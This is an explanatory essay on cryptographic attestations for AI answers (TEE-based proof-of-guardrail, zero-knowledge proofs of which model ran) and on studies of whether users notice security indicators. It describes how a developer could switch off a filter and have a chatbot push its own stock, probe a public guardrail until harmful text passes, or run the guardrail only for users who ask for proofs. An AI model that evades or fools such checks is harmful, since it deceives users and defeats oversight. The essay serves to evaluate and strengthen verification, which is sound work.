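# Will ordinary users check AI safety attestations, or ignore them?

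## What an AI safety attestation says and who could check it

An attestation is a signed statement about what a computer system is or did that others can check. AI companies and researchers have begun to produce attestations for AI services. Some describe a whole service, for instance by stating that nobody at the company can read users' conversations. Others describe a single answer, for instance by stating that a particular model wrote it or that a safety filter screened it. Providers now offer evidence for claims that users previously had to take on trust, but the evidence does little for users unless a person or program examines it.

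Suppose a person asks a financial chatbot whether to buy shares in a company. Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a demonstration page from an AI company, works through this case with a fictional product called ALICE Finance Copilot. The chat window carries three badges: "Safety-first AI", "Fact-checked responses" and "Neutral & unbiased". In one version the maker has quietly switched off the fact-checking filter and has instructed the model to push ALICE stock, with exaggeration if necessary. The answer promises tenfold returns within a year. In the other version the filter runs, and the answer recommends talking to a licensed adviser. The three badges are the same in both. What differs on the screen, apart from the advice, is a small line under the second answer: "Guardrail attested · click to verify". (A guardrail is software that screens an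 AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for safety.)

That line is also just text, so a dishonest company could print it under the first answer as easily as it printed the badges. Only someone who followed the link and examined what was behind it would find out.

### What lies behind the badge

Most attestations of this kind start in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the operator should not be able to read or alter. When a program loads into the TEE, the hardware computes a hash of the code, a short string that changes if even one character of the code changes. This hash is called the measurement. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that the operator cannot extract, and the signed document goes to whoever wants to check it. Engineers call this procedure remote attestation. The verifier is the person or program that checks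 the signed document.

A verifier can interpret a measurement only by comparing it with a reference value, which is the published fingerprint of the code that should be running. In the ALICE demonstration, the measurement is a string of 96 letters and digits.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), which introduced a service based on a trusted execution environment (TEE), acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found ways around the guarantees of such hardware. Anyone who relies on a TEE is relying on the chip maker or cloud company behind it.

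The signed document can also include a hash of the question and the response, so that it covers one answer as well as the machine. This makes it a per-response proof, meaning an attestation or mathematical proof tied to one AI answer. The guardrail proof in the ALICE case is of this type. A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. The provider proves mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing secret inputs such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system of the same name that produces such proofs for single responses from commercial models.

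A much simpler option is for the provider to sign a record with its own key. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a small file that records, among other things, which model the provider names, which policies it applied and whether it allowed or blocked the request. The signature shows that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the named model ran. Song objects that receipts of this sort are statements "by the party whose cheating we want to detect". A chat window could use the word "attested" for any of these methods, so a person who wants to know how far to trust it has to ask who signed and what they were in a position to know.

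### What an attestation can claim

One claim an attestation could make is that a particular model produced the answer. Customers who pay for access to a model over the internet cannot see which model is running. Song lists ways a provider could save money at their expense: using a smaller model when demand is high, running a compressed copy of the advertised model, keeping less of the conversation in memory, or using less computation for reasoning. When a provider does this only occasionally, customers cannot detect it from the text of the answers.

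Another possible claim is that a particular guardrail ran, as in the ALICE case. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that demonstration, limits this claim to guardrails with public source code, because a verifier otherwise can't know what a fingerprint represents.

The claim that has reached consumers on a large scale is about who could read their data. Private inference means running an AI model, usually inside a TEE, so that the provider cannot read the user's data. Apple has offered it since 2024 as Private Cloud Compute, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes its extension to Google's data centres. Meta built its own version for WhatsApp and in May 2026 began to roll out Incognito Chat, a private mode for its AI assistant that uses this system, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito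 Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026).

Finally, an attestation can record which audit a model passed. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) load a model and a safety test into a TEE together, run the test there, and publish the signed score to a transparency log, a public, append-only record that outsiders can check for improper entries. When a person later uses the model, each answer comes with a document that links it to the question, the model and the model's score.

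These claims do not imply one another. *NanoZK* (2026), another zero-knowledge proof system, can keep the model's weights and even the user's question secret from the verifier, but the provider still reads the question in plain text. A user could therefore have proof of which model answered but no privacy. A conversation that nobody else can read may also contain bad advice.

None of these attestations amounts to a claim that the answer is safe, as Jin and colleagues say directly. In their test, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples. The proof that the guardrail had run would still have been valid for the examples it missed. Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a malicious developer can also keep testing against it until something gets through. An attested audit has the same gap. The model that Schnabl and colleagues tested produced toxic output in 2.4% of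 cases in one benchmark, and a signed record of that score would be accurate even when the model produced toxic output. Chueayen's draft puts the correctness of a decision "outside any evidence format".

The claims can also be narrower than they sound. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that ordinary remote attestation certifies the software on a device but does not guarantee what the device then computes. Tsyrulnikov (2026) proposes a format for TEE-backed receipts in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* and notes that the hardware typically produces its attestation when the service starts up, rather than for each answer. A receipt in that format shows that a key belonging to an attested program signed the record, but does not by itself show that the model files named in the record were the ones in use.

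### Four tasks inside one word

"Checking" an attestation involves at least four tasks, and they call for very different abilities.

1. Validate the signature or the proof. This is arithmetic. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues it took a computer about five thousandths of a second.
2. Compare the fingerprint with a trusted reference value. The comparison is trivial for a machine, provided that someone has given it the right value to compare with.
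3. Judge whether the attested code is any good. Somebody has to read the guardrail's source, test it, try to break it and decide whether it suits the purpose.
4. Act on the result, by withholding a message, ignoring an answer, leaving a provider or penalising one.

The main difficulty in comparing fingerprints is deciding which expected value to trust. In the ALICE demonstration, a user can take the value from a program image that the developer released, or rebuild the program from its source code and compute the value independently. A user who takes the released value and never looks at the source learns that the developer is running the program it published, but not what that program does. WhatsApp's software compares the measurement with a ledger that a third party keeps. Apple's devices accept only server software that Apple has approved, so the same company writes the software, makes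 the device that checks it and decides what passes. Apple responds to concerns about this by publishing the software for outsiders to inspect, which leaves them to judge its quality.

In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body that develops internet standards), Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues distinguish the verifier, which appraises the evidence, from the "relying party", which uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. They also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the system being examined, from trust, which is "a choice one makes about another system". Most of the judgement about trustworthiness happens in advance, when somebody chooses the reference values and writes the rules that the verifier applies. The routine work can then run without people, but a green tick on a user's screen reflects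 an earlier decision by someone the user has probably never heard of.

Jin and colleagues predict that most casual users will rely on the judgement of the wider community of researchers and testers rather than evaluate a guardrail from its code themselves.

### Who could do the checking

There are six plausible candidates.

- The user, who reads the answer and stands to lose if it is wrong, but who usually has neither the tools nor the training to judge code.
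- The client, meaning the app, browser or device through which the person uses the service. It can validate signatures and compare fingerprints every time without tiring, though often the company that made it also runs the service.
- Outside reviewers, such as security researchers who inspect published code out of curiosity or for a reward.
- Resellers and other businesses that build products on somebody else's model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the developer who trains a model is in general not the company that serves it to the public, so there is often a commercial customer in the middle with money at stake.
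- Auditors, whom a provider, a customer or a regulator appoints to examine a system and who may have powers that other checkers lack.
- AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf and could examine a service's evidence before dealing with it.

The person who receives the evidence need not be the one who checks it. Birkholz and colleagues describe two common arrangements. In the "passport" model, the provider sends its evidence to a verifier and shows the result to anyone who asks. In the "background-check" model, the relying party forwards the provider's evidence, without reading it, to a verifier of its own choosing. Under either arrangement, a chatbot user might see only the verdict.

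In the seven use cases that Birkholz and colleagues set out, the relying parties are network equipment, servers, a watchdog timer and organisations with confidential records, but not consumers reading a reply. Tsyrulnikov's draft for AI receipts includes the end user, after the auditor and the compliance officer. Some systems are suitable only for specialists. *Sable* (2026) produces proofs for auditors, and only for models whose weights are already public, because the proofs leak information and roughly 20,000 of them would expose a secret model.

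### The nearest precedent, and where it stops

The closest thing to a precedent is HTTPS, the protocol behind the browser padlock. It encrypts traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody on the network in between can read or change it. Encryption alone does not establish who is at the other end, since an attacker in the middle could offer their own key. *Browsers and Certificate Validation*, a guide by the company SSL.com, explains that the site therefore presents a certificate tying its key to a named owner, and a certificate authority such as SSL.com vouches that the two belong together. *Securing Web Transactions* (Haag, Souppaya and colleagues, 2020) says that browsers can check this because the authorities' root certificates come with the software on the user's machine. With HTTPS, cryptographic evidence reached nearly everyone who uses the web, machines did the routine checks,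 and people saw a small symbol and an occasional warning. Researchers have spent years studying how people interpret both. As with AI safety attestations, what HTTPS certifies falls short of safety. The security company Sophos, reporting an FBI warning about the padlock, noted that HTTPS signifies an encrypted connection and not a legitimate site; criminals can get valid certificates for free.

The analogy with browser certificates holds best for private inference. WhatsApp's software checks the attestation while setting up the connection, before any message leaves the phone, almost exactly as a browser checks a certificate. If the check fails, the app can block the message.

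The analogy with web certificates is weaker for proofs about models and guardrails, because a certificate concerns a connection and these proofs concern a piece of content. The browser compares the name in a certificate with the address the person meant to visit, and people have at least some idea of what their bank's address looks like. Nobody would recognize the fingerprint of a good guardrail, which changes whenever the developer updates the program. The institutions are also less complete. For TEEs, the hardware vendors' keys serve roughly as root certificates, but Chueayen's format assumes that the verifier already holds the provider's key and doesn't specify how the verifier gets it. No equivalent of a certificate authority comes preinstalled to vouch that a guardrail works.

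The timing also differs, because a browser examines the certificate before it shows the page, while a proof about an answer cannot exist until the answer does. In FlashProve-Next, proving begins in the background after the response has finished. Unless the app holds the text back, the person asking about ALICE stock could have read the advice and bought the shares by the time a check failed. But a proof about content can still be used after the conversation ends. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a user could take the signed record of a bad answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something. HTTPS protects a page on its way to the reader but does not leave the reader with a signed copy.

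## How a proof attached to one answer is made and checked

A proof about a single answer has to tie the words on the user's screen to whatever the provider claims produced them. Jin and colleagues use a TEE to tie a response to a public guardrail. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, uses a zero-knowledge proof instead of special hardware to tie a response to the weights of a particular model. (Song's *FlashProve-Next*, mentioned above, is a separate paper.) Checking a FlashProve proof takes a computer more than 3,000 times as long as checking a guardrail proof, and neither check shows whether the answer is good.

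### Wrapping a public program around a private agent

Proof-of-guardrail is meant for AI agents run by someone other than the user, such as a bot on a messaging service. The developer wants to show that a specific open-source guardrail screens the bot's replies, but wants to keep the bot's prompts and set-up secret because they are valuable.

The solution is a public program, called the wrapper and written *f*, that surrounds the private agent. It contains the guardrail and its settings, and all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through it, including calls to outside tools. Jin and colleagues built theirs for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and reply to messages by itself. Their wrapper is a complete system image that includes a small version of Linux. When it starts, it isolates the agent from the network and sets up a relay, containing the guardrail, as the agent's only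 route to a language model.

One answer then comes about as follows.

1. The TEE loads *f* and computes its measurement, *m*.
2. The developer's agent goes into the running wrapper as a secret input.
3. A user's message, *x*, arrives. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response, *r*.
4. The wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), a fingerprint of the message and the response together. This is called a commitment, because nobody can change either text afterwards without changing the fingerprint.
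5. The TEE puts *m* and *d* into a document and signs it with a key that the developer cannot reach. The user receives the response and the document.

The TEE takes the measurement, *m*, before the developer loads the agent, so *m* depends only on public code. If the developer loaded the agent first, *m* would also depend on the secret prompts, and no outsider could work out what it should be.

The verifier first checks that the signature leads back to a certificate published by the TEE's maker or operator, in this case Amazon Web Services (AWS). A forged document would fail this check. The verifier then checks that the measurement equals the one it expects for the open-source wrapper, which exposes a doctored guardrail. Finally, it checks that the hash of the message and response, as the user has them, equals *d*. This catches a developer who lets the guardrail approve one response and then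 shows the user another.

The TEE signs whatever data the wrapper passes to it, without checking that *d* has anything to do with a conversation. The verifier can rely on *d* only because the wrapper's code is public and anyone can confirm that it hashes the real message and response, so even the third comparison depends on somebody having read that code.

Jin and colleagues simulated each of these frauds. They ran 10 tests with a line of the guardrail's code changed, 100 with a random byte of the signed document altered, and 100 with the response altered. Verification failed every time, as it should have. These tests show that the software works as designed, but they did not include attacks on the TEE hardware or attempts to get harmful text past an unmodified guardrail.

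### What it costs the developer

The extra security slows the agent down. Responses took 25% longer to write inside the TEE in one set of trials and 38% longer in another, and the two guardrails ran 28% and 30% slower. Encryption and the network relays account for most of this. Producing the signed document added only about 98 milliseconds to a response that takes two or three seconds to write. Running the guardrail can take far longer than producing the proof. Loki, a fact-checking tool that extracts the claims from a response and searches the web for each one, took about 16 seconds without a TEE and 20 seconds with one.

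Hosting is the larger expense. An ordinary cloud machine that can run OpenClaw costs about one cent an hour, or roughly $8 a month. The machine for the TEE version costs 19 cents an hour, or roughly $140 a month, mainly because this kind of TEE has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory. Jin and colleagues expect that the trust gained can be worth more than this where users have little reason to trust developers. They may be right, but their experiments measured machines, not users, so they provide no evidence that anyone would choose a bot because it comes with a proof.

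They did put the system on Telegram, and their sample conversation gives some idea of what a user would see. Someone with $20,000 in savings asks whether to put all of it into a newly launched token called XYZ, and asks the bot to attest its answer. The bot advises strongly against it. Below the advice, it prints a few technical lines, including "tee_verified: true", a measurement and a hash. It then explains that "you (or your infra)" can check them by hashing the exact text of the response, comparing the result, and running Amazon's tools on the signature. To get the full document, the user has to type a special command, which returns 6,484 characters of code.

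The line "tee_verified: true" is only text, like the badge in the ALICE demonstration. The Telegram version also leaves the user's message out of *d* and commits only to the response. A valid document therefore shows that these words passed through the guardrail, but not which question they answered. That matters little when the advice is as explicit as the reply about XYZ, but it would matter a great deal if the reply were only "Yes, that is safe."

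### A valid proof of a mediocre filter

The guardrails in these experiments were far from reliable. On unsafe content, the filter Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe items (its recall), as noted earlier, and 59% of its alarms were correct (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines these two rates into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.56. At those rates, for every 100 unsafe items, the filter would raise about 38 false alarms over harmless items and miss 46 unsafe ones, all of which could have valid proofs.

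Loki did better at spotting falsehoods, catching 81% of the non-factual examples, but it also classed 39% of the factual ones as false. A user who saw a proof that a fact-checker had run would probably not guess either figure.

Even an accurate filter would be vulnerable to a malicious developer who tests against its public code. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that has bypassed its guardrail but still presents valid proofs alongside false advice. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the agent, which the TEE never measured, run its own commands and get around the guardrail from inside. Jin and colleagues' remedy is to let developers add only prompts, not executable code, to the wrapper.

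The experiments also leave a gap because Llama Guard 3 did not run inside the TEE. The wrapper sent text to it over the internet through a commercial service, and reached the agent's own language model, GPT-5.1, in a similar way. The proof covers the code that makes these calls and can also cover security measures that ensure they reach the genuine service, but it does not cover what the service runs. If the company hosting the filter substituted a weaker model, every signature would still be correct. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services.

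A proof covers only one response, so a developer who could predict which users would ask for proofs could run the guardrail for them and leave it off for everyone else.

For these reasons, Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They recommend that verifiers accept proofs only for best-practice guardrails, which the wider community would choose through research, shared benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses). If casual users rely on that community's judgement, as the researchers expect, the proof is useful to them only after other people have tested the guardrail, agreed on a verdict and put it where the users' software can find it.

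### FlashProve ties an answer to a set of weights

The guardrail proof does not show which model produced the reply, and FlashProve addresses this gap. Parties other than the provider could also interfere with a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services, which forward requests to models that other companies run and could substitute a cheaper one, and attackers who tamper with the text.

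孙 (2026) describes FlashProve's two stages in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*. In the first, the provider encodes the model's weights and publishes a commitment to them, which fixes one exact set of weights without revealing them. This is the same idea as *d* above, applied to billions of numbers instead of a short conversation. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes, and Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it can be used for about 16 million requests.

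The second stage happens once per request. The provider first sends the reply to the user. Separate hardware then repeats the computation and records its steps, including the multiplications and rounding. It uses this record to generate a proof that the computation used the committed weights, followed the stated rules and produced that reply.

The proof is far smaller than the computation because it relies on spot checks. The prover encodes a record of its computation so that any error spreads across the whole record, and checking a modest number of random places will almost certainly reveal it. In a live exchange, the verifier would pick those places. FlashProve instead uses hash functions to derive them from the prover's committed data, so the prover can't choose them and doesn't have to wait for a verifier. The result is a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check later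 without contacting the prover. According to Razzaq, Anthropic expects the hash functions to also protect the system against quantum computers.

Much of the speed comes from the model's design. In some of Maverick's layers, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to one of 128 sub-networks called experts, so each token uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. FlashProve produces proofs only for the parts that ran. Because a provider could otherwise cheat by running a different expert, FlashProve also proves that the router chose the right one, without revealing which it was.

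To check a proof, the verifier needs the proof, the commitment, the input and the output. If the check succeeds, the verifier knows that the committed weights produce that output from that input. The weights and intermediate results stay secret, but the model's general architecture does not.

Checking the proof requires the input, which could be a problem in consumer products because the input to many chatbots includes hidden instructions placed before the user's question. In the ALICE example, the person asking about shares could not check the proof without seeing the company's instruction to push ALICE stock. If the company did disclose that instruction, the proof would be valid, because the advertised model did write the bad advice, as its operator had told it to.

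A commitment identifies a set of numbers, so someone also has to connect those numbers with a model's name and its record in safety tests. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, considers this the main attraction of proving which model is running. An auditor or user could find out whether the model in service is the one that outsiders evaluated, or a modified version to which the results no longer apply. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, notes that evaluators could also confirm that they are testing the model the public gets. If evaluators attached their findings to a commitment, a proof about an answer would carry some information about safety, but that information would come from the evaluators and be only as good as their tests.

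孙 describes another use that Anthropic has in mind, in which a company proves that a model spent at least a million tokens searching a piece of software for security holes and found none. The proof would establish that the search took place, but not that the software has no holes. Similarly, if a filter misses 46% of what it should catch, the fact that it does not flag a message does not show that the message is harmless.

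### Who checks the checker

A proof is worthless if the verifier, the software that checks it, also accepts false proofs. Anthropic took unusual care over this, partly because its model Claude helped build the system and, as Constantin reports, Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team wrote the central guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. The guarantees are that the verifier accepts honest proofs, that it rejects false claims (a property called soundness), and that the proofs reveal nothing secret.

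FlashProve comes with two verifiers. One is written in Lean, and machine-checked mathematics shows that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). It is slow and serves as a reference. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the fast one is correct but not a mathematical guarantee.

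Anthropic also cautions that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs) and does not promise that they match. People have to check this by reading the Lean statements by hand, because a computer can confirm that a theorem follows but not that it is the intended theorem. The program that produces the proofs is not formally verified, so it needs an ordinary code review.

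### What the headline figures cover

Razzaq, Pogorelec and Constantin all report that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes (18.78) and takes about 17 seconds to check. Some accounts give 21 seconds because the time depends on how many threads, or parallel streams of work, the processor runs. Razzaq, citing the performance guide published with the code, gives 17 seconds for 24 threads and 21 seconds for one. The check doesn't need a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large AI models.

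The 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) in "a 1,024-token request" include both the prompt and the answer, and are the most that the prototype can handle. 孙 adds that in the main test each proof covered only the first token of output after the prompt, by showing that the model gave it the highest score. The team also tested proofs that covered every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in the time needed to produce them. The figures are therefore probably a fair guide to how long it takes to prove a short answer, but the tests did not measure long conversations.

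Making a proof takes the provider much more computation than checking it takes the user. Producing a proof takes between 70 and 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. According to 孙, this compares proving with the phase in which a model reads existing text, not the slower work of writing a reply token by token, so the ratio could be different for a full answer. The test also used a version of Maverick that the team had converted to whole-number arithmetic. Commercial services commonly use other formats, and 孙 lists such differences in calculation among the obstacles to checking real services.

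If a reply leaks a secret, a failed check cannot undo the leak, because the proof comes after the reply. Anthropic describes the work as intermediate progress. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

### Twenty answers a day

Suppose someone receives 20 answers a day from AI services and wants to check every one. The table is based on the assumption that each exchange fits within FlashProve's limit, though many would not.

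| | Proof-of-guardrail | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to download per answer | about 6.5 kilobytes | 18.78 megabytes |
| Evidence to download per day | about 130 kilobytes | about 376 megabytes |
| Checking time per answer | 5.1 milliseconds | 17 seconds (24 threads) or 21 seconds (one thread) |
| Checking time per day | 0.1 seconds | 5 minutes 40 seconds, or 7 minutes |

The amounts in the first column are negligible on any device, and those in the second are inconvenient but feasible. A home computer could do the work in the background. On a phone, 376 megabytes a day comes to about 11 gigabytes a month, which would use up many people's data allowance, and the processor would probably take longer than the ones in the tests.

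The provider would find the second column harder to accept. On a single H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, FlashProve makes 24 proofs together in about 223 seconds, or a little over 9 seconds each. Twenty answers would occupy the chip for about three minutes. For a million users with the same habits, the provider would need about 2,150 such chips running day and night just to produce proofs. 孙 quotes reactions from the social network X, including one person who wondered who would pay for it.

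These figures are falling fast. The earlier open-source system VerInf also produced a proof for Maverick, covering 1,000 tokens. 孙 reports that it was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores. At that rate, checking a day's worth of 20 answers would have taken more than two weeks. The gap between the two systems is very large, though the exact ratio means little because the tests used different hardware and set-ups.

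The limit on length may also be temporary. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports a claim by the company Attestable that it has produced proofs for sequences of 16,000 tokens on one H100, using a smaller model than Maverick. But as of 12 August, the company had published nothing that would let outsiders repeat the measurements.

### What a faster computer would not fix

The size of the proofs, the 17 seconds, the GPU bill, the cap on length and much of the delay are computational obstacles, and better mathematics and cheaper chips would reduce all of them. But something else stands between ordinary users and verified AI. With proof-of-guardrail, checking answers already takes a user only a tenth of a second a day, so making it faster would make no difference to them.

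Software could remove some of the remaining inconvenience. An app could automatically fetch the document, hash the response and run Amazon's tools, and machine-readable receipts like those Chueayen proposes would make that easier. Checking would still take some human attention, which is harder to measure than processor time.

Other obstacles need human judgement. The user or someone else has to choose which measurements and commitments to accept, read the wrapper's code and the Lean statements, and decide what a failed check means. If the hash of the advice about XYZ did not match, the developer might have tampered with the response, or the user might have copied it with a stray space at the end, and the check would fail the same way in either case.

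## Whether people notice a security sign, or its absence

People have to notice an attestation before they can interpret it or act on it. The "Guardrail attested" line in the ALICE demonstration is a passive indicator, a sign that appears on the screen without interrupting the user. The browser padlock is another, and researchers have been testing since the early 2000s whether people look at such signs. Many people can find one when something has prompted them to think about security, but far fewer react when a sign that should be there is missing.

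### Where people look

Whalen and Inkpen (2005), in *Gathering evidence*, used an eye tracker to see whether people looked at the security signs in web browsers. Participants commonly looked at the lock icon, but hardly anyone clicked on it to learn more, and people stopped looking for security information once they had signed in to a site.

In *Comparative Eye Tracking of Experts and Novices in Web Single Sign-on* (Arianezhad, Camp and colleagues, 2012), 11 of the 16 participants looked at the lock and 7 at the letters "https", but only after the researchers had primed them by drawing their attention to security. Before that, while they were busy with something else, nobody looked at any security sign.

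Some people probably do notice security signs. Arianezhad and colleagues told 19 people that the study was about social media, and asked them to log in to other websites through Facebook, in most cases with their own accounts. Although nobody had prompted them to think about security, most glanced at the "https" or the site's address at some point. They looked most when they were about to hand over information, during the first Facebook login and when a page asked them to share personal information with Amazon.

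Two of the logins in that experiment used a service without encryption, so no lock or "https" appeared. The six security experts were the participants best equipped to know what was missing, but at one of these logins none of them looked at where the signs would have been. Six people is a tiny group, and they were using an account that the researchers had lent them, so they had little to protect.

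### Taking the signs away

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) directly tested whether people notice when a security sign is missing. They recruited 67 people around Harvard University who were customers of the same bank, and paid them $25 each to look up routine information on the bank's website. Some played a fictional customer, and some of these received a hint that the customer cared about security. Others used their own accounts and real passwords. Everyone first logged in normally. At the next login, software on the laptop removed the lock icon and the "https" from the browser.

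All 63 people whose actions the researchers could verify typed in the password, including 27 who were using their own accounts. When the task sheet asked about difficulties, nobody mentioned the missing HTTPS indicators. Ignorance of the indicators does not fully explain this, because three participants later mentioned them when explaining how they had reacted to something else.

The next login removed a sign that was much harder to overlook. The bank's customers had each chosen a picture that appeared whenever they logged in, and the bank repeatedly told them not to enter a password without it. The researchers replaced the picture with a notice, with "maintenance" misspelled, saying that the bank was upgrading the feature. Of the 60 people whose responses they could verify, 58 logged in anyway, including 23 of the 25 who were using their own accounts. A full-page warning at the last login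 stopped nearly half of the participants, though by then they had already been shown two other clues.

Real customers may well be more careful than these results suggest. Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, review the criticisms: nearly all the participants were students, they sat in a university classroom with a list of tasks to finish, and they may have felt obliged to obey. Three people had refused to sign the consent form because of privacy concerns, so the most cautious customers may have excluded themselves. Schechter and colleagues also found that, over the whole experiment, role players behaved less securely than people using their own accounts, so any study that relies on pretend passwords may exaggerate carelessness. Even so, the 27 people using their own accounts ignored the missing padlock too, though with so few of them, the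 true share who would have stopped could still be as high as about one in ten.

Lee and Bauer ran the picture test outside the laboratory. They built an imitation bank and recruited 482 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Most participants logged in five times over at least five days to report the deposits that made up their pay. Every login page told them not to enter their password if they did not recognise their picture, and to send an email instead. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture, and 73% entered their password.

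That leaves 27% who did not log in, compared with 8% of the bank customers using their own accounts. Some of them followed the instructions and sent an email. A few of those who logged in said they would never have done so at their real bank. Even so, the result is poor for a sign that came with written instructions on the same page.

In the standard version of the imitation bank, 75% of participants logged in without the picture, but only 7.5% agreed afterwards that they had not looked at it before entering their password. Either people overestimate their attention, or many of them noticed the picture was missing and logged in anyway. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but a survey that only asked people whether they look at security signs would not have revealed the problem.

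Making the picture more prominent did little to stop people from logging in without it. When Lee and Bauer enlarged it to nine times its area, 87% still logged in, which was no improvement. When participants had to click on the picture before entering a password, 74% still logged in. Lee and Bauer suspect that people clicked without noticing that it was the wrong image. Fewer people, 57%, logged in after a blinking picture vanished. Of the 11 variations, only this one differed significantly from the standard version, and only barely, so the result may be due to chance.

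Lee and Bauer also describe a more encouraging experiment by Herzberg and Margulies, in which about 60% of users detected fake login pages that lacked their picture. The users were taking computer science courses, knew attacks were coming and could earn bonus marks for spotting them. The researchers also excluded from the results the 26% who made no effort to look. The 60% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate only for trained and motivated people.

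### Paying people to look

The best evidence that people do use passive indicators comes from Kelley and Bertenthal (2017), in *Real-World Decision Making*. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to judge whether it was safe to log in to each of a series of websites. Participants earned $2 plus a bonus that shrank as they took longer or made mistakes. The 172 people in the final analysis logged in to 84% of the sites with "https" addresses and 61% of those with "http" addresses.

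A difference of 23 percentage points is substantial. But the participants' only task was to decide whether a site was safe, and they still accepted three out of five unencrypted sites. Those who knew more about security were no better at rejecting them. The scoring may have made the participants look worse than they were, because they lost 20 seconds for wrongly rejecting a safe site and only 10 for wrongly accepting an unsafe one, which gave them a reason to log in when in doubt.

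Some sites in the same experiment had false addresses but used encryption. Participants logged in to 65% of these sites, and were more likely to do so when a lock was present, because they noticed the lock and were misled by it.

### How websites taught people to ignore the gap

The signs worth checking on a website are the "https", the domain name, the lock in the browser's own frame, and the display for a special type of certificate that verifies a company's identity. Studies reviewed in *Reinforcing bad behaviour* (Stebila, 2010) found that people often relied instead on the kind of site, the kind of information it asked for, or a line of text on the page saying that it was secure. People also had trouble telling the browser's frame from the page inside it. *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) describes an experiment in which 23% of participants did not look at the browser's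 signs at all.

Stebila then examined the login pages of 125 popular websites in September 2009 and found that the sites were part of the problem. Seventy-five of the pages arrived without encryption, so the browser displayed no lock. Nineteen of these, including Facebook's, encrypted the password when the user submitted it, so the login was probably safe despite the missing lock. Of the banks, 70% put a picture of a lock on the page itself, which doesn't prove that the connection is secure. Only five of the 125 sites avoided every misleading practice on Stebila's list.

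Anyone who refused to type a password without seeing a lock could not have used most of these sites. Stebila concludes that ordinary browsing trains people to disregard security signs. The audit does not prove this, because it covered websites and not their users.

### When Chrome hid the company name

Encryption is now far more common, and browsers look different. A team at Google ran the largest and most modern test. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) studied extended-validation (EV) certificates, which verify a company's identity. To get an ordinary certificate, a website's owner only has to prove control of the domain. For an EV certificate, the owner paid more and waited days or weeks while a certificate authority checked which legal entity was behind the site. Browsers then displayed the company's verified name beside the address. A criminal who copied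 PayPal's website was not supposed to be able to get an EV certificate in PayPal's name, so an alert customer could notice that the name was missing.

For two weeks in January 2019, the team hid the verified company name from 1% of the people using Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Both groups could see the padlock and the address. Each group included millions of copies of the browser. The users had not volunteered for a security study and were browsing as usual, with their own accounts and money.

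| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name visible | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all page visits that went to these sites | 6.18% | 6.18% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Forms submitted per 100 visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Saved card details used when Chrome suggested them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started per 100 visits | 3.77 | 3.44 |
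| Visits in which the user opened the site-information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last row shows a statistically significant difference. The sample was large enough for the 95% confidence interval to rule out a fall of more than about 0.3 forms submitted per 100 visits. So if hiding the name did deter people from submitting forms, it stopped fewer than one form in a hundred.

The site-information panel opens when someone clicks on the padlock or the company name. People who could see the name opened the panel more than ten times as often as people who could not, but they made little more use of its contents. Fewer than 5% of the people who could see the name opened the panel during the two weeks. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people either clicked the name by accident, because it was a large target, or were curious about it without it affecting their decisions.

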